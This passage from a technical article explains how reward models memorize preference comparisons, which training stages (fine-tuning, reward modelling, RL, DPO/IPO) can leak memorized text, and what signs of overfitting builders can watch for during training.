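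### What the reward models memorized

Reward models gained more from having trained on a comparison when the rater's preference was stronger. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because a good reward model would get clear cases right without having seen them and reserve memorization for difficult ones. They suggest that the Bradley-Terry loss is responsible, since the model can always lower it by widening the score gap on pairs it already ranks correctly.

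The training loss on PRISM may have caused part of this pattern. It included the strength of preference, following a method from Llama 2 that widens the target gap between the two responses' scores by up to one point when the preference is strong. The Llama 2 paper reports that this term helped on clear-cut pairs and hurt on similar ones.

Community Alignment has no ratings of preference strength, so Verhoeven and colleagues estimated it from how often different raters picked each response to the same prompt. If one rater chose A and another chose B, the reward model's probabilities for the two choices must add up to 100%, so they average 50% however much the model memorizes. This arithmetic keeps disputed pairs from having high training probabilities on average, and it explains part of the link between strong preferences and memorization.

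PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to favour the style of particular ones. The reward models had to memorize the comparisons in which a usually preferred language model lost. This shortcut had some basis, because the reward models' ranking of the 21 models closely matched the raters' own.

In Community Alignment, the reward models performed poorly on held-out comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all these people joined in a second recruitment wave. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed, and concluded that the reward models had memorized traces of the recruitment wave. But almost everyone in that wave belonged to this education group, so the data can't separate the effect of the wave from the effect of the raters' own preferences.

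**Exceptions to simple rules.** Length and complexity influenced the reward models' preferences about twice as much on held-out comparisons as on training comparisons. On new pairs, the models tended to favour the longer and more complex response. When the shorter response had won, they relied mainly on memorization to get the pair right. Similarly, they readily learned to favour responses that did what the user asked, but had to memorize cases where raters preferred a refusal. In PRISM, the winning responses in the most heavily memorized comparisons were often brief, sometimes a single word.

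If training accuracy keeps rising over repeated passes because the reward model is memorizing exceptions to "longer is better", the model may still apply that rule to every new prompt. Adding comparisons in which a short answer or a refusal wins would then be a better remedy than making more passes over the few already in the dataset.

None of this shows that repetition causes the three patterns. Verhoeven and colleagues measured memorization only after three passes, deliberately training for longer than was best for accuracy, and didn't vary the number of passes or copies. A reward model trained for one pass might show the same patterns more weakly, or different ones. Because the learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, they could have tested this without extra training by scoring checkpoints saved at the end of the first and second passes.

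The held-out averages are also noisy because each comes from only five runs. If a comparison's probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs, the average has a standard error of about 0.09. The links between features and memorization are correlations, so changing a response's length might not change how much a reward model memorizes it.

### Which training stages pass on memorized text

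A reward model outputs only a score, so text it has memorized could reach a chatbot only indirectly, if the reward model gave high scores to passages from its own training data. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* with Gemini Nano-1, a 1.8-billion-parameter Google model that suggests missing pieces of computer code.

They used 6,554 Python programs written by a larger model. In 1,489 of them, they inserted invented file paths that looked like personal information, such as a folder with someone's full name, and labelled these as good completions. They used only 100 different paths, so each appeared in about 15 programs. They then gave the final model the code around a missing piece and checked whether it reproduced the original piece. A completion counted as memorized if it differed from the original by at most 10% and a control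 model never trained on the programs did not come as close.

| Where the data was used | Does the final model reproduce it? |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example code | In most cases, if the model had already memorized it before reinforcement learning |
| Training the reward model | Unlikely |
| Reinforcement learning | Possible, but the risk is low and depends on the training settings |
| Direct training on preferences | More likely than through a reward model |

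Fine-tuning trains the language model to predict the example code token by token. Reinforcement learning uses only the prompts, so the model never has to predict the original completions. For direct training, Pappu and colleagues used IPO, a relative of DPO, on models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Like fine-tuning, IPO trains on the completions themselves, comparing the probabilities of the chosen and rejected ones.

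They advise using sensitive preference data for a reward model, not for direct training. The same caution probably applies to DPO, though they didn't test it. The experiments date from 2024 and cover only small models and code, so the risk may be larger or smaller for today's chatbots. Verhoeven and colleagues, who knew of no earlier study of memorization inside reward models, warn that what a reward model has memorized can distort its scores even if it doesn't leak its training text. Reinforcement learning then passes those distortions on.

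### Signs of trouble during training

In Verhoeven and colleagues' runs, the training loss dropped sharply at the start of the second and third passes, and the average gradient size jumped. Such a drop shows that the reward model has partly memorized the comparisons from earlier passes. If accuracy doesn't also improve on a validation set that shares no prompts with the training set, the extra pass is mostly adding memorization.

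The same check works within a single pass if the dataset reuses responses. The builder can record the loss on each comparison just before the model trains on it, then compare the losses for responses that appeared earlier in the pass with the losses for new ones. A growing gap suggests that the model is memorizing individual responses. OpenAI addressed this problem by grouping all comparisons on a prompt.

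Validation accuracy can hide overconfidence, so the builder should track validation loss for reward models too. A model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident has a loss of 0.61. If its confidence rises to 95% while its accuracy stays at 70%, the loss rises to 0.93. It also helps to report accuracy separately for comparisons that the shorter response or a refusal won. If accuracy falls on these comparisons but holds steady overall, the model is relying more on simple rules.

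For DPO, validation loss is a poor guide to which model will perform best. Barla and colleagues found that stopping training when the loss was lowest gave a worse model than stopping at other points. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing learning rates and values of $\beta$ on five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With the loss reversed so that perfect agreement would score 1, its rank correlation with test results was only 0.18 for chat and 0.10 for knowledge and reasoning. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest validation loss gave the worst chat results. They ran each setting only once, but the correlations are too weak for validation loss to be useful in choosing settings.

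A better check is to save the model regularly, have each version answer the same new prompts, and compare the answers with those of the starting model. Mahadik and colleagues recommend using several chat tests instead of one. Two AI judges ranked the settings almost identically for all but the smallest model. Rankings after about 30% of training matched the final ones fairly well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.90. A builder can therefore drop poor settings early but has to keep testing the rest, because an early check can't detect a decline that begins in a later pass.

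Before releasing a model trained with DPO, the builder can also check for memorized text using Pappu and colleagues' method. The builder gives the model a prompt and the first half of a chosen response from the training data, then checks whether the model completes the rest almost word for word when the starting model doesn't. The first responses to test are those that won in many duplicate rows.
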